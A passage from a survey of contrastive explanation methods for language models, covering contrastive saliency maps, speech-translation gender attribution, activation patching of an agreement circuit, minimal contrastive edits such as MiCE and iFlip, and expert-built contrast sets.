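| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Across the three methods, three measures and two models, the contrastive version does better in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception is the dot product for gradient × input on GPT-2, which falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Most of the gains are small, however, and even the best GPT-2 maps are not much better than random.

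The averages hide large differences between paradigms. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the evidence is a few words before the predicted word, and contrast raises the mean reciprocal rank of gradient × input on GPT-2 from 0.50, which is below random for that paradigm, to 0.86. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the evidence is immediately before the predicted word, and contrast lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.51. The ordinary map probably does well here because it ranks the preceding word highly whatever the question is. When an adjective separates the evidence from the predicted word, as in "those lucky guys", contrast raises the score from 0.35 to 0.48.

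Contrast generally helped more when the evidence was further from the fact. Across paradigms, the correlation between distance and gain on GPT-2 was between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the method. On GPT-Neo it was 0.41 and 0.56 for the two gradient methods but −0.51 for erasure. Ordinary erasure on GPT-Neo already ranked some distant evidence first nearly every time, which left little room for contrast to improve it. With only about a dozen paradigms, none of these correlations is very reliable.

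The test measures agreement with linguists' expectations. A model could predict "themselves" because of some other word that tends to occur with plurals, and a faithful map would then score badly. Yin and Neubig's results are consistent with this concern. Contrast improved every method on every measure when GPT-2 gave the acceptable word a higher probability, but the results were mixed when it gave the unacceptable word a higher probability. In the latter cases, the evidence either didn't affect GPT-2's prediction or was outweighed by something else, so it's unclear that a good map should highlight the evidence at all.

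A further problem with the polarity paradigm is that the real evidence is a missing word, which no map can highlight. "Ever" is unacceptable in "Even these trucks have ever slowed" because the sentence lacks a word like "not" that would permit it. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation should cite this kind of absence, but the rule instead marks "even", which appears in both sentences.

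### Grouping the foils

A foil can be any word in the vocabulary, so Yin and Neubig also looked for groups of foils that require the same evidence. They used the ten most frequent words in each of eight parts of speech as facts, with 500 Wikipedia sentences for each. For every sentence, they made a contrastive map against each of 10,000 foils. They then joined each foil's 500 maps for a given fact into one vector and clustered the vectors with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points.

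Many clusters match grammatical categories. For the fact "he", one cluster consists of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself", while the words closest to "she" in GPT-2's embeddings also include "he", "they" and "we". "Page" has a cluster of plural nouns, and "go" has one of singular verbs such as "looks" and "needs". "Black" has one cluster of colours and another of nationalities and regions, so the evidence for "black" over "green" differs from the evidence for "black" over "Asian". In one sentence, where "black" was presumably the start of "black holes", the word "relativity" helped the model predict "black" rather than another colour.

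Some clusters are less clear. The examples for "back" and "five" are almost the same list of very common words, beginning "the", "to", "a", "in", "and", so we learn little from them about adverbs or numbers.

The formula for gradient × input also limits what its clusters can show. Each contrastive map is the fact's map minus the foil's. Unless the maps are rescaled first, the fact's map shifts all 10,000 points by the same amount, which doesn't change the distances k-means uses to group them. The fact therefore affects the clusters only through the choice of sentences. Foils cluster together because their own logits respond to the context in similar ways, which isn't specific to the contrast with "he" or "page".

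The experiment required 800 million maps and took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors. Yin and Neubig left out erasure because they considered it too slow. But a single run with one word erased gives the logits of all the foils, so erasure's computing time depends mainly on the length of the sentence. Erasure may be the faster method when there are thousands of foils.

### From text to speech

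The same scores work for translation, where the model's input includes the source sentence and the translation so far. In one of Yin and Neubig's examples, a model translating "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" into French translates "it" as the masculine "il". The ordinary map highlights the English "vase". With the feminine "elle" as the foil, the map also highlights the French "nouveau vase", where the masculine gender is visible.

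When a model's input is a recording, an explanation can highlight parts of the sound instead of words. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that translate English speech into French, Italian or Spanish text. To translate "I was curious" into Italian, a model must choose between the masculine "curioso" and the feminine "curiosa". The English words don't indicate the speaker's gender, but the model may use the voice. To find out whether it does, they divided the spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, into small regions. They masked random sets of regions 20,000 times per example and recorded how the probabilities of the two forms changed.

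Because a word may consist of several tokens, Conti and colleagues first needed a probability for the whole word. Multiplying the token probabilities can mislead when one word is the beginning of another. In one translation the model wrote "studentessa", a female student, yet the product was 0.899 for that word and 0.908 for the masculine "studente". The second figure includes the cases in which "studente" continues into "studentessa". When they required the word to end there, the probability of "studente" fell to 0.004.

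They then compared two scores. Let p be a probability before masking and p′ the probability after it. The difference scorer is the contrastive erasure score applied to probabilities:

(p_fact − p′_fact) − (p_foil − p′_foil).

The relative scorer is Jacovi and colleagues' δ, which measures how much the fact's share of the two probabilities falls. These invented numbers show how the two scorers can disagree.

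| Region masked | p of "curiosa" | p of "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Sound of the word "curious" | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Cue to the speaker's gender | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Masking the word "curious" makes both forms less likely in the same proportion, so the word isn't evidence for one gender over the other. The difference scorer still gives it a score of 0.60, because the foil's probability was already too small for its fall to affect the score much. Whenever the fact is far more probable than the foil, this score is nearly the same as the ordinary one.

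The experiments confirmed this. For French, maps from the difference scorer correlated at 0.93 with ordinary maps, compared with 0.33 for the relative scorer. Conti and colleagues also deleted the highest-scoring regions and measured coverage, the share of cases in which the model still produced one of the two forms. With the difference scorer, coverage fell below 20 per cent after they deleted 2 per cent of the input, which suggests they were removing the word itself. With the relative scorer, coverage was still above 30 per cent after they deleted 20 per cent of the input.

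Conti and colleagues counted how often the model switched to the foil in cases where it still produced one of the forms. Deleting the top 5 per cent turned more than 70 per cent of feminine forms masculine, but the rate for masculine forms levelled off at about 30 per cent. They suggest that masculine may be the model's default, in which case there is no masculine cue to delete. The difference was smaller in a second type of model, where the rates for both genders were between 30 and 60 per cent.

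The result counts against subtracting probabilities, but not against subtraction in general. In the table, masking "curious" barely changes the log of the ratio between the two forms, while masking the gender cue lowers it by about 6. Subtracting log-probabilities would therefore also have separated the two regions. It may even work better when the model is very confident, since the relative score hardly changes when the odds drop from 900:1 to 90:1.

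Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, used the relative scorer to find out which parts of the sound matter. They analysed only the 37 to 47 per cent of examples in which masking up to 20 per cent of the input flipped the gender. In the more accurate of their two types of model, the maps highlighted first-person pronouns such as "I", which link the gendered word to the speaker. The useful information was spread across the frequency range, and the resonances of the vocal tract mattered more than pitch, which researchers had assumed to be the main cue. Of the 197 feminine forms the model produced in Spanish, 173 were the rarer form of that word in its training data, so it wasn't just choosing the more frequent form.

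### The same difference inside the model

Input maps identify words or sounds but not the machinery that connects them to the output. Researchers who study circuits, small sets of internal components that carry out a particular behaviour, look for that machinery. The components are mostly neurons and attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token position to another. The usual tool is activation patching, which takes three runs, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes:

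1. In the clean run, the model processes the input of interest and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, part of the input is damaged, so the output changes.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that a single component gets its saved value from the clean run.

If the patch restores the original output, the component carries the relevant information. The score is normally a logit difference, for the same reason as in the input maps. A head that raises the logits of all verbs equally leaves "is" minus "are" unchanged. The fact and foil can also be groups of words. In the language-switching paper, a trigger phrase makes a model switch from English to French, and the score is the mean logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens.

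A contrast isn't always available. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the attention heads that handle verb agreement in different languages. Where verbs change with their subject, it measures how much of the logit difference between verb forms a patch restores. Some languages have no second verb form to serve as a foil, so comparisons that include them have to use the logit of a single word.

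*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from Pythia-1b, a small open model. It uses sentence pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which call for "is" and "are". The agreement gap G is the average of log p(is) − log p(are), which equals the average logit difference between the two verbs. G was +3.48 for the singular sentences, or odds of about 32 to 1 in favor of "is", and −3.48 for the plural ones.

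To find the neurons involved, they ranked each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the gap with respect to that activation. This is contrastive gradient × input applied to neurons instead of words, with some simplifications in how they computed the gradient. They used the ranking only to pick candidates, then added a few neurons by hand and tested the set with two interventions.

The first replaces the components' activations with their average over many sentences. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears:

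(G_original − G_averaged) / G_original.

The second gives the components the values they have in the partner sentence, so that "key" is processed with activations from "keys". Sufficiency is how far this moves the gap towards the partner's:

(G_original − G_swapped) / (G_original − G_partner).

A set of 18 neurons and one attention head accounted for most of the gap between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinet". Averaging their activations cut the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 per cent. Swapping their activations moved it to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83 per cent, so the model preferred "are". Ten of the neurons act at the subject and mostly respond to plurals. The head carries this information to the position just before the verb, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. On sentences from Wikipedia, necessity was 73 per cent and sufficiency was 82 per cent.

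This is stronger evidence than the BLiMP test, because Yao and colleagues changed the components and saw the preference reverse. The circuit is still incomplete. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal, and the circuit fails on sentences with an added adverb.

The circuit also changed during training while the behaviour stayed much the same. Pythia-1b had learned agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when two heads in layer 15 carried the information. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. A map of the input might well look identical at both stages, with "key" highlighted.

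### Mistakes without a matching pair

Patching needs two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, and real mistakes rarely come with such a pair. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* and return to input maps. They studied errors that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks, taking the first wrong token as the fact and a better token as the foil. Their method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the logit difference between the two tokens backwards through the layers to the input tokens.

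Finding a foil was often difficult. Tan and colleagues kept a failure only if replacing the wrong token with the foil led the model to a correct answer, and if the wrong token's logit was more than one higher than the foil's. Only 17 to 21 per cent of failures met both conditions on the three benchmarks covering instruction following, coding and agent tasks, compared with 41 per cent in mathematics. A looser rule would have kept more, but most of these failures had no clean pair of tokens to compare.

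For the failures that did qualify, the maps were often informative. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbade commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma where "and" would have been fine, and in its map the word "commas" in the instruction had almost no weight against that choice. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word counted clearly against the comma. Ignoring a relevant word like this was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Tan and colleagues identified the patterns by reading the maps themselves, but they also found that masking about two of the top-scoring tokens was usually enough to stop the model from making the error.

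Mathematics was the exception. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the logit difference through the layers. In one case, the smallest model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20. After correctly writing "1.4", it gave "0" a higher logit than "1" as the next digit. No word in the prompt favours either digit, so the explanation presumably lies in how the model did the calculation.

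## How does a small edit to the text explain a prediction?

A saliency map can only score words that are already in the input. Another way to answer "why this output rather than that one?" is to rewrite part of the input until the model produces the foil, and to offer the rewriting as the explanation. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, call such a rewriting a contrastive edit. For a fixed model f and an input x, it is a mapping e such that

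f(e(x)) = foil.

The edit may delete, replace or insert words, so e(x) can be longer or shorter than x.

Different foils require different edits. In one of Ross and colleagues' illustrations, the question is where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer". If the foil is "on the bed", deleting "not" is enough, because pillow cases in use are on the bed. If the foil is "in the laundry hamper", the edit has to replace "clean" with "dirty". Each edit changes one word of the question and shows a different reason for the answer.

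Their method also produced edits for a real model. In one passage, a letter to a woman called Ann, her hosts promise to meet her "at the train station", and the model predicted that she would travel by train. With "on foot" as the foil, the method replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot", and the model's prediction changed. A different foil, such as "by car", would have required different replacement text.

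### How MiCE finds an edit

The method, called MiCE, uses two models. The predictor is the model to be explained, which MiCE leaves unchanged. The editor is T5, a language model originally trained to fill gaps in text. MiCE first trains the editor further and then uses it to search for edits.

To train its editor, MiCE scores each token of a text by the size of the predictor's gradient, as in a gradient-norm map. It blanks out the highest-scoring 20 to 55 per cent of the tokens, puts the text's label in front, and has the editor restore the missing words. In a film review, those words are often the ones that express an opinion, so the editor learns to use the label when it fills the gaps. The label can be the gold label or the predictor's own output, so people without labelled data can also use the method.

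The search for an edit then goes as follows:

1. MiCE blanks out some share of the input's tokens, between 0 and 55 per cent, again choosing them by gradient.
2. It writes the foil in front of the text, and the editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. The predictor labels all 15 versions.
4. MiCE tries a smaller share if one of them received the foil and a larger share if none did. It tries four shares in a round.
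5. If no version has received the foil, MiCE keeps the three that the predictor thought most likely to be the foil and starts another round from those. It stops after three rounds.

The first round can produce 60 versions and each later round 180, so MiCE can try up to 420 versions before the search fails. Editing a film review of about 230 tokens took 15 seconds on average.

### Flip rate, minimality and fluency

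Ross and colleagues evaluate the edits with three measures that most later work has kept in some form. One is the flip rate, the share of inputs for which the method finds an edit that changes the prediction to the foil.

Minimality is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original text into the edited one (the word-level Levenshtein distance), divided by the number of words in the original. Lower scores are better. Changing "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for children" takes one insertion and one substitution, and the original has five words, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4.

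Fluency is a ratio comparing how well a language model predicts each word from the words around it in the edited text and in the original. A ratio of 1 means the two texts are equally predictable.

They tested MiCE on RoBERTa models for three tasks: predicting the sentiment of IMDb film reviews, predicting the topic of newsgroup posts, and answering RACE's multiple-choice questions about short passages. The foil was always the label with the second-highest probability. The table covers editors trained on the predictor's own labels, and each cell gives the flip rate, the share of the text changed, and the fluency ratio.

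| Version | IMDb | Newsgroups | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.000; 0.173; 0.981 | 0.992; 0.261; 0.968 | 0.915; 0.331; 0.981 |
| Editor trained on random gaps | 1.000; 0.257; 0.958 | 0.968; 0.378; 0.928 | 0.799; 0.440; 0.953 |
| Editor with no extra training | 0.995; 0.360; 0.960 | 0.941; 0.418; 0.938 | – |

Gold labels made little difference except on RACE, where they raised the flip rate to 0.945.

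The flip rate is the least informative of the three numbers, at least on IMDb. An editor with no extra training flipped the prediction for 99.5 per cent of the reviews, and so did nearly every other weakened version. When Ross and colleagues withheld the labels in both the training and the search, the flip rate was 99.4 per cent, though the edits changed 37 per cent of the text instead of 17. With hundreds of attempts and only two labels, some edit will nearly always flip the prediction. The training mainly makes the edits smaller, and only when the label is given in both the training and the search. When it was given in only one, the edits changed at least 33 per cent of the text.

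The excellent fluency ratios, just below 1, may overstate how fluent the edits are. They are computed with the base version of T5, the same model that Ross and colleagues trained as the editor, and it may well assign high probability to text in its own style.

A comparison with human edits used 76 reviews from a contrast set, a collection in which experts had rewritten each review to change its gold label. The experts changed 15 per cent of a review on average and MiCE changed 18 per cent, but MiCE altered only about 30 per cent of the original words that the experts altered.

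### Finding errors and artefacts

In one RACE passage, George takes his friend Mark up in a small plane and does tricks. Afterward, Mark thanks him for "those two trips", and explains that he means his first and his last. Asked how often Mark went up, the predictor chose "twice" instead of "only once". With the correct answer as the foil, MiCE rewrote the end of the passage so that Mark thanks George for "tricks" and no longer mentions a last time. This suggests that Mark's joke had misled the predictor. Ross and colleagues offer the hypothesis that the predictor can't handle non-literal language, which a developer could pursue, but one passage isn't enough to confirm it.

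Many edits together can support a broader claim than a single edit can. One IMDb review praised a film at length and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed the score to "4/10", and the predictor relabelled the review as negative although the rest was still full of praise. To test whether this was a pattern, Ross and colleagues took the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, for which editing at most 5 per cent of the text had been enough to change the label. They then looked for words that MiCE removed or inserted much more often than the words' ordinary frequency would predict. When the foil was "negative", the removed words that most exceeded this prediction were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". When it was "positive", "4/10" came first, ahead of "ridiculous" and "horrible". The predictor evidently used the score, but it is less clear how often the score decides a label, because Ross and colleagues selected the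 reviews that were easiest to flip.

They also planted an artefact by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer in a tenth of the RACE training passages. The problem could not be detected from accuracy, because a predictor trained on this data scored 84 per cent on the test set, the same as the normal one. It was visible in the edits, 17.2 per cent of which inserted the phrase. One passage states that all of a man's children went to a certain university. MiCE inserted the phrase followed by a claim that three of them got good marks, and the predictor switched from "All" to "Three".

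No saliency map could have revealed this, because the phrase wasn't in the original passage. The 17.2 per cent is hard to interpret, though, because Ross and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the normal predictor, and an editor trained on the altered passages might have learned the phrase from them alone.

### Edits made without consulting the model

MiCE searches for edits that change one particular model's output. Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) writes edits without consulting the model being explained. It is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of similar sentences. A user gives it a sentence and can add a code for the kind of change wanted, such as negation, deletion or a change of quantity, or mark with blanks where the change should go. Someone then runs the explained model on the edited sentences and keeps the interesting ones. For this reason, *Post-hoc Interpretability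 for Neural NLP* (2021) calls it somewhat questionable whether Polyjuice's edits are grounded in the model. That objection seems too strong, since the model's outputs on the edited texts are real, however the texts were produced. But Polyjuice doesn't search for the smallest edit that changes the prediction to a given foil.

Polyjuice also produces edits that leave the output unchanged, which methods that search only for flips discard. Wu and colleagues tested a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. The first question asks how to help a friend experiencing serious depression, and the second how to help "a friend who is in depression". The model was 98.2 per cent confident that they were duplicates. SHAP, a saliency method that masks words to see what they contribute, gave "friend" a low score and "in depression" a high one. Yet replacing "friend" with "woman" changed the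 output to "not duplicate", while replacing "in depression" with "suicidal" left it the same.

Masking "friend" removes information but leaves the rest of the question matching the other one, while replacing it with "woman" adds information that the other question lacks. The changed prediction may therefore be correct, which makes it stronger evidence of a flaw in the saliency score than of a flaw in the model.

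Wu and colleagues then chose edits whose effects contradicted the SHAP scores and asked 13 graduate students to predict the model's output for the edited texts. The students had already seen the scores and tried about six edits of their own per example, but they were still wrong 45 per cent of the time, close to the error rate of guessing. Choosing surprising cases guarantees some errors, but the students' own edits help to explain the rate. In 84 per cent of those edits, they changed one of the words with the highest scores, so they learned little about the other words.

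### Two edits for one headline

A news classifier puts the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" in the science and technology section. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" moves it to business. So does replacing "time" with "investment" instead. The two edits suggest different explanations, and we can't choose between them by size because each changes one word. Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2022), who give this example in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, consider the first edit more informative because it changes what the headline is about.

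Their method, CAT, builds this preference into the search. It relies on 42 additional classifiers, each of which scores a text for one subtopic, such as medicine or politics. Let ζ(x) be the list of these scores for a text x, and let y be the original label. CAT looks for the edited text x′ that maximises

‖ζ(x′) − ζ(x)‖∞ − β·(number of subtopics that changed) + λ·max over j ≠ y of (f(x′)ⱼ − f(x)ᵧ) + η·p(x′) − ν·d(x′, x).

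The first term is the largest change in any subtopic's score, so it rewards an edit that clearly adds or removes a subtopic. The second penalises an edit that changes many subtopics' scores by more than a fixed threshold. The third rewards a high score for some label other than y. The fourth rewards fluent text, measured by its probability p under a language model, and the fifth rewards a small Levenshtein distance d. The Greek letters are the weights on the terms.

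CAT also reports which subtopics changed. For "Search providers seek video find challenges", it replaced "Search" with "Healthcare" and "video" with "to", which changed the prediction to business. It listed medicine as added, and Windows and cryptography as removed. These labels help a reader describe the edit, but they come from classifiers trained on other data, so they aren't evidence that the explained model has a concept of cryptography. The third term also allows whichever label is easiest to reach, so CAT chooses the foil and a reader can't ask about a particular one.

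The same difficulty affects MiCE. It draws the editor's words at random from the likelier candidates, so a second run could return a different edit, and the small overlap with the experts' edits suggests that many edits are possible. Ignatiev and colleagues' logical definition of a contrastive explanation already allowed several minimal sets of features for one prediction. An edit isn't wrong because others exist, but it shows only one way to reach the foil, and a reader who sees a single edit may think it is the only one. Showing several different edits avoids that mistake but makes the explanation longer.

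### Large language models as editors

Training an editor for every task takes a lot of work, so newer methods ask a large language model to make the smallest change that would alter the label, with mixed early results. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) introduced one such method, FIZLE, and found that Polyjuice often flipped labels but produced text far from the original. On natural language inference, Polyjuice still did better than all the large models. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024), in *CEval*, compared MiCE and other specialised methods with a prompted Llama 2 and found that none was best overall. Llama 2 wrote well but had difficulty flipping labels, while the methods that were best at flipping them with small edits tended to write worse text.

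A language model that gets only one attempt gets no feedback on whether its edit worked. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) therefore puts the language model in a loop with the classifier, BERT. The language model edits the text and BERT labels the result. If BERT gives the requested label, the loop stops. Otherwise the language model tries again with feedback, which may be BERT's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced BERT's prediction, or a critique written by the language model itself.

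The table compares this loop with three earlier methods, all using Llama 3.3 70B as the editor. CGG identifies the important words for the editor, and Causal What-Ifs has it reflect on its own edits. Each cell gives the flip rate, the similarity to the original, and the perplexity. Similarity is the cosine between vectors representing the two texts' meanings, so higher is better. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text, so lower is better.

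| Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 0.924; 0.868; 35 | 0.416; 0.707; 57 | 0.534; 0.929; 42 |
| CGG | 0.887; 0.869; 53 | 0.526; 0.694; 122 | 0.271; 0.937; 47 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 0.922; 0.788; 32 | 0.636; 0.461; 44 | 0.420; 0.904; 41 |
| iFlip, written critique | 0.996; 0.895; 37 | 0.900; 0.527; 64 | 0.680; 0.861; 69 |

On film reviews, iFlip flips the label more often than the other methods and stays closer to the original text. On news topics it more than doubles FIZLE's flip rate, but similarity falls from 0.71 to 0.53, which is too low to call the edits small. Inference remains difficult for every method, perhaps because an edit has to change how two sentences relate, and that doesn't depend on only a few important words.

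Most of the improvement seems to come from repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues ran several variants with a smaller editor, OLMo2-7B. Averaged over their four test settings (they edited SNLI's premises and hypotheses separately), FIZLE flipped 40 per cent of the labels. The loop flipped 75 per cent with no feedback and 80 per cent with feedback that listed random words as important. With genuine feedback of a single kind, it flipped between 75 and 81 per cent. Repeated attempts and a check by the explained model also account for most of MiCE's flips. Stopping at the first success matters too, because the editor often undid successful edits in later rounds.

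None of these numbers can be compared directly with MiCE's. Wang and colleagues count any change of label as a flip, even if the new label isn't the one requested. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) applies a stricter measure to edits that a model writes to explain its own answers. Similarity of meaning is also a poor substitute for edit distance, because an editor can rephrase every sentence and still score well on similarity. Wang and colleagues observe that language models often rephrase whole sentences.

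*Truth or Twist?* (2025) notes that researchers increasingly use the same language model to write the edits and to judge whether the label has flipped. This may inflate some reported flip rates, if the model counts more of its own edits as successful than another classifier would. iFlip avoids this problem by using BERT to judge the edits. Nearly all of this evidence is also limited to English. According to *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), researchers had evaluated MiCE, Polyjuice and FIZLE only in that language.

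### From a flip to an explanation

An edit that is small, reads well and produces the foil may still include changes that made no difference. In the letter to Ann, MiCE also turned "Our town is small" into "Our house is small", which probably didn't help produce the prediction that she goes on foot. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits aren't strictly minimal, since part of an edit might have been enough to produce the foil. An average edit to a 230-token review involves about 40 changes, or 17 per cent of the review's length.

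Testing every combination of 40 changes would take about a trillion runs. A faster method is to undo the changes one at a time, keep each one undone if the model still produces the foil, and repeat until no more can be undone. Each remaining change is then necessary to the edit, in the sense that undoing it alone would stop the model from producing the foil. A smaller combination might still work, because changes can cancel each other out.

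Even a single word can carry several features. El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, criticize highlighting for this reason. If "slow" made a review negative, highlighting it doesn't show whether its meaning or its grammatical role affected the prediction. Replacing the word doesn't fully solve the problem, because changing "friend" to "woman" specifies a gender but also removes the relationship to the person asking. Trying "man", "stranger" and "sister" in the same place would help separate the two effects.

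It is harder to tell whether the model ordinarily relies on the feature that an edit changes, because a flip only shows that the change was sufficient in this text. For example, the planted phrase was absent from the original passage, so it can't have led the predictor to answer "All". It explains the answer only in the sense that no such phrase appeared beside "three". Lipton's Difference Condition allows such explanations, but a great many other absent phrases would presumably have changed the answer too.

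The best way to find a general tendency is to make the same edit to many texts, since a single changed prediction can't show one. Wu and colleagues did this with a model for natural language inference, using 895 sentence pairs that it had correctly labelled neutral. Adding "not" or "n't" to the hypothesis changed the label to contradiction about 43 per cent of the time. Replacing the first word of a phrase with "no", as in "No woman is looking out the window", did so 93 per cent of the time. Some of the new labels were right, but many were wrong.

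A second reply is to choose the feature in advance and measure how far the output moves when that feature changes, whether or not the label flips. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) uses restaurant reviews that annotators had rewritten to change one named feature, such as making good service bad. The difference between the model's outputs on the two versions estimates the effect of service on its output for that review. A language model can write the second version when no human one exists, and the human versions can be used to check the resulting estimates. This method comes much closer to measuring reliance, but only for features that someone thought to name. A search like MiCE's can find a feature nobody suspected, such as the numerical scores in film reviews. Deleting the score from every review that has one and counting the labels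 that change would then show how much the predictor depends on it.

Finally, an edit may work because it makes the text strange. One newsgroup post discussed the history of a New York sports stadium. MiCE changed the prediction to the foil, "alt", a class whose posts come from a group about atheism, by replacing team names so that the stadium became home to "the New York Atheists". The edit did change the prediction, but it reveals little about what separates ordinary posts in the two classes. Polyjuice discards edits that are much less probable than the original under GPT-2. Even so, crowd workers judged only 76 to 86 per cent of the remaining sentences likely to have been written by a native speaker.

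El Zini and Awad tested MiCE and Polyjuice for related problems on restaurant reviews. On their strictest setting, they could connect only about half of the edited texts to other reviews through a chain of close neighbours. They found more connections when they relaxed the setting, and the result also depends on how densely their 977 reviews cover the possible texts. When they altered the input reviews slightly without changing the meaning, MiCE's edits ended up further from real reviews with the foil's label, while Polyjuice's stayed about as close as before.

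Whether a strange edit is a bad explanation depends on its purpose. An adversarial example is a small change that keeps a text's meaning but makes the model wrong, and searching for one is much like searching for a contrastive edit. The change from "7/10" to "4/10" is arguably both, because the review still praised the film. The edit is useful to a developer looking for faults, but for someone who wants to know why the predictor called an ordinary review positive, it only suggests a possible reason, which needs checking on unedited reviews.

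## What does a contrast set show about a model?

People who know a task well build a contrast set by making small changes to a test example, most of which change its gold label. They then check whether the model's output changes too. A search for a contrastive edit instead keeps changing a text until the model's output changes.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) proposed the method because ordinary test scores can be misleading. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test parts. Any habits of the people who wrote the examples affect both parts, so a model that learns those habits scores well without learning the task. In SNLI, for instance, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment pairs but are common in contradictions. In DROP, a set of questions that require counting and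 arithmetic over a passage, the most frequent answer to "How many...?" is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage.

Gardner and colleagues say a dataset has systematic gaps when it lacks the examples on which a simple rule would fail. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the new data will have the same gaps.

### How experts build a set

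The formal definition uses the term "decision boundary", but here it refers to the correct labels and not to a model's own boundary. Consider every possible input with its gold label. The local decision boundary around a test example x, the pivot, consists of the labelled inputs close to it:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where d is a distance between inputs and ε is a small number. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually chosen so that the new label y′ differs from the pivot's. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every member right, including the pivot.

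Gardner and colleagues leave the distance d to expert judgement. The experts, usually the dataset's creators, list the abilities the task should require and then edit test examples to probe those abilities. In one example, a sentence correctly says that a photograph shows two similarly coloured chow dogs face to face. Changing "two" to "three", "chow dogs" to "cats" or "similarly" to "differently" makes the sentence false. Nearly all the words stay the same, so a model can't get the whole set right by associating the unchanged words with "true".

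The experts write their edits without consulting a model, because otherwise they might choose edits that suit one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes, so writing about 1,000 takes roughly a person-week. Only edits for grammatical parsing took longer, at 15 minutes each.

### Results in 2020

The team made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. The table shows results for seven of the datasets, as percentages. Most scores are accuracies, but DROP uses F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, and MC-TACO requires an exact match.

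| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence about two images true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English: what does a phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
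| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Every model did worse on the edited examples, by up to 25.7 points on DROP. This could be because the edited examples were harder, so the researchers tested themselves on four datasets, with nobody answering examples they had written. Their scores fell less than the models' did: 0.4 points against 9.6 on IMDb, 1.2 against 4.6 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 against 15.2 on ROPES, and 6.8 against 15.1 on Quoref. Difficulty could explain nearly half of the models' drop on Quoref, but much less on the other three datasets.

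### Why accuracy doesn't determine consistency

Suppose a model has 90 per cent accuracy on 100 sets of four, so 40 of its 400 answers are wrong. If each mistake falls in a different set, 40 sets fail and consistency is 60 per cent. If the mistakes fill ten sets completely, only those ten fail and consistency is 90 per cent. If the errors are independent, consistency is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. In general, for sets of n members and an accuracy of a,

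max(0, 1 − n(1 − a)) ≤ consistency ≤ a.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar result for pairs and proves that every value in the interval is attainable.

Comparing the observed consistency with the value for independent errors can show how a model fails. One example is the parsing test, which uses phrases such as "with..." that can modify either the verb or the noun before them. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders" the phrase modifies "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it modifies "demanded". The percentages in the table match 97 correct originals and 69 correct edited sentences out of 150. Both sentences were correct in 26 pairs, compared with about 45 expected if the errors were independent.

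The parser therefore got exactly one member right in 114 of the 150 pairs. Since there are only two plausible choices, this nearly always means it made the same choice both times. Its choice seems to have depended mainly on the verb, noun and preposition, and little on the words that followed. Yet the same type of parser had scored 95.7 per cent on the Penn Treebank, a standard test.

On BoolQ, by contrast, the model's errors were concentrated in a minority of sets. The sets have nearly six members on average. If all were that size and errors were independent, consistency would be about 17 per cent, but it was 59 per cent.

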